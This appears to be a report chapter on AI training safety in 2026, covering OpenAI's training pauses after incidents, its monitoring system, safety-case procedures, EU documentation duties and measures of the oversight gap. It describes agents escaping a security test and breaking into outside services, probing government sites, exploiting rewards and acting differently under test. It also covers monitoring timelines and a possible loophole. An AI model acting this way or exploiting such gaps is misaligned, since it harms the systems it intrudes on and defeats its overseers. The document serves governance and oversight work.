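*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Staff saw them in summer 2026 while trying out a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

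A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also broke into four other services.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

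Another reason, besides the break-in, was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that level while it is still in development, even if there are no plans to release it.

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training with tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored.

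If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The company also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause. By November it could halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Nearly all of the delay would therefore come from recognising the problem and deciding what to do. The November rules remove that delay in the clearest case, a model in training that reaches the internet, by stopping the job automatically.

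After the summer pause, OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in late September, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It did so hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents on federal websites, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". By October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing a return to frontier training with stronger defences.

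These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop its most important training runs and accept the delay. They are weaker evidence that oversight works, because each came after agents had already acted on outside systems or after staff had seen failures during use. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

### A written argument before each run

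Days after the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases as standard for decades, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

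The procedure has five main steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes the safety argument. It covers training against misbehaviour, containment of the model and live monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
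3. Senior leaders review the argument, among them the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time during training, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security hole, the company starts its plan for pausing every run that relied on it.

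The leaders responsible for a run are judged in their performance reviews on its safety argument and on the handling of any incident. Auditors get enough access to verify the safety argument. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, staff can request the original transcripts, and the company publishes its conclusions.

Several of the guidelines apply directly to automated training. OpenAI wants agents to find and repair tasks that a model could exploit for reward, and wants researchers to track whether a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. It also wants to keep transcripts from training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) also mentions a requirement that staff be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. If such a model had marked answers or written training data for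 another model, the company would need to know which results to discard.

The individual veto is a real change from the *Preparedness Framework*, under which an advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. The veto helps more when the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If all three rely on the same summary and overlook the same things, the chance stays close to 50 per cent. The dissenting report is therefore probably as important as the veto, because it gives the reviewers a source that the training team did not write.

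The automatic pause guards against an alert that nobody sees, but it may leave a loophole, because an engineer could acknowledge an alert and let the run continue. The August rule, under which a run should pause unless the teams can show that the alarm is false, is stricter on this point.

Oversight is harder when agents change the run after reviewers have approved it. Meituan's agents made 20 changes in one run, including new values for the entropy bonus and a new penalty. After such changes, a safety argument about the original recipe might no longer apply, and senior leaders are unlikely to reconsider it each time. A workable rule might let agents adjust settings within approved ranges and repair graders after testing the repair on stored answers, but require a new review before they add a term to the reward. The safety argument would then have to cover everything the agents may do within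 those limits.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them. Outsiders can do little to check how well the guidelines work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

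### Explaining a choice that a search made

The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation covering such choices and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request, though some openly released models are exempt. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must describe the training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the model is designed to optimise for, and the data and computing power used. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe their evaluations and, where applicable, their adversarial testing and alignment work.

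The annex calls for a rationale but does not require a person to have made the choice. A developer could therefore answer that a search tried many values and this one scored best. That answer may be true, but it explains very little, and the winning score may be due in large part to luck.

A useful answer would give the outer measure and the reason for choosing it, the range of the search, the number of candidates and seeds, and the winner's result on new seeds. It would also state the assumptions people made beforehand, such as that results from short trials predict results from long ones. Most of this is easy to record during a search but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

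How well a developer could explain what the model is designed to optimise for depends on the method. After a Eureka search, the developer can hand over one reward program of a few dozen lines. After a run with Meituan's system, an accurate explanation would need a dated list of graders and rewards, because both changed during training. After population-based training, the developer would have to trace the successful weights back through all their ancestors. With a learning rule stored in a network, such as Disco103, the developer could describe the training tasks and the results, but could only partly explain how the rule works.

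The duty also leaves gaps. The provider must judge which of hundreds of automatic changes count as "key". The documentation covers the model that reaches the market, so it may omit abandoned versions, even though one that learned to cheat could be the best evidence of a flaw in the measure.

Companies' own frameworks may leave a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Its process for assessing and reducing those risks applies to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might evade oversight. Many of the decisions that AutoRL automates come earlier, during training, the stage that the September guidelines address.

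### Measuring the automation of research

Regulators and company boards also need to know how much of the work AI is doing. Chan and colleagues worry about how fast AI research will move once AI systems do much of it. Many copies of an AI system could work around the clock, and better AI could produce better training methods, which would produce better AI. Institutions would have less time to respond at each step. Safety research might also fall behind, because its progress is harder to measure than gains in capability.

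AutoRL gives some support to the last concern. Every search described here improves whatever somebody can score, and a grader for mathematics is much easier to write than one for honesty.

The evidence on speed is less clear. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could slow any acceleration, and that faster progress could also improve defences or prompt governments to act. Computing power limited the speed of Meituan's longest run, which even instant repairs would have shortened by only about 4 per cent. A training recipe that doubled the speed of learning would save far more time, but none of the agents' proposals for a new learning rule reached training.

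Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can widen even when people do more oversight. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review. The team needs ten hours of review and does all ten. Agents then raise the number of changes to 200, which need 100 hours of review, and free enough staff time for 40 hours. People now spend four times as long on review, but the gap has grown from zero to 60 hours. Better tools could close it by cutting each review to 12 minutes, if the shorter reviews caught as many faults.

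Chan's team proposes 14 measures for tracking these changes. For oversight, the team considers three the most practical for companies to start with: how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what AI systems have permission to do. A permission list for Meituan's system would show that an agent may rewrite the training grader and stop the run but may not alter the evaluation. Companies could also count incidents in which an AI system subverted its instructions or controls.

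To show how far automation has gone, companies could report how many researchers they have, how they use computing power, and what share of their research spending goes on capital such as computers. The team recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures, perhaps combining them across the industry.

No single measure is enough. A fall in the time researchers spend on review could mean that the tools have improved or that people have stopped reading. OpenAI's research reports already give success rates for different kinds of task and show how often people stepped in, but a success rate does not show how many bad changes got past a reviewer. To find out, a company would have to recheck a sample of approved work for faults that everyone missed. Chan and colleagues propose such retrospectives, and rate them as the most laborious of the oversight measures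 for companies.
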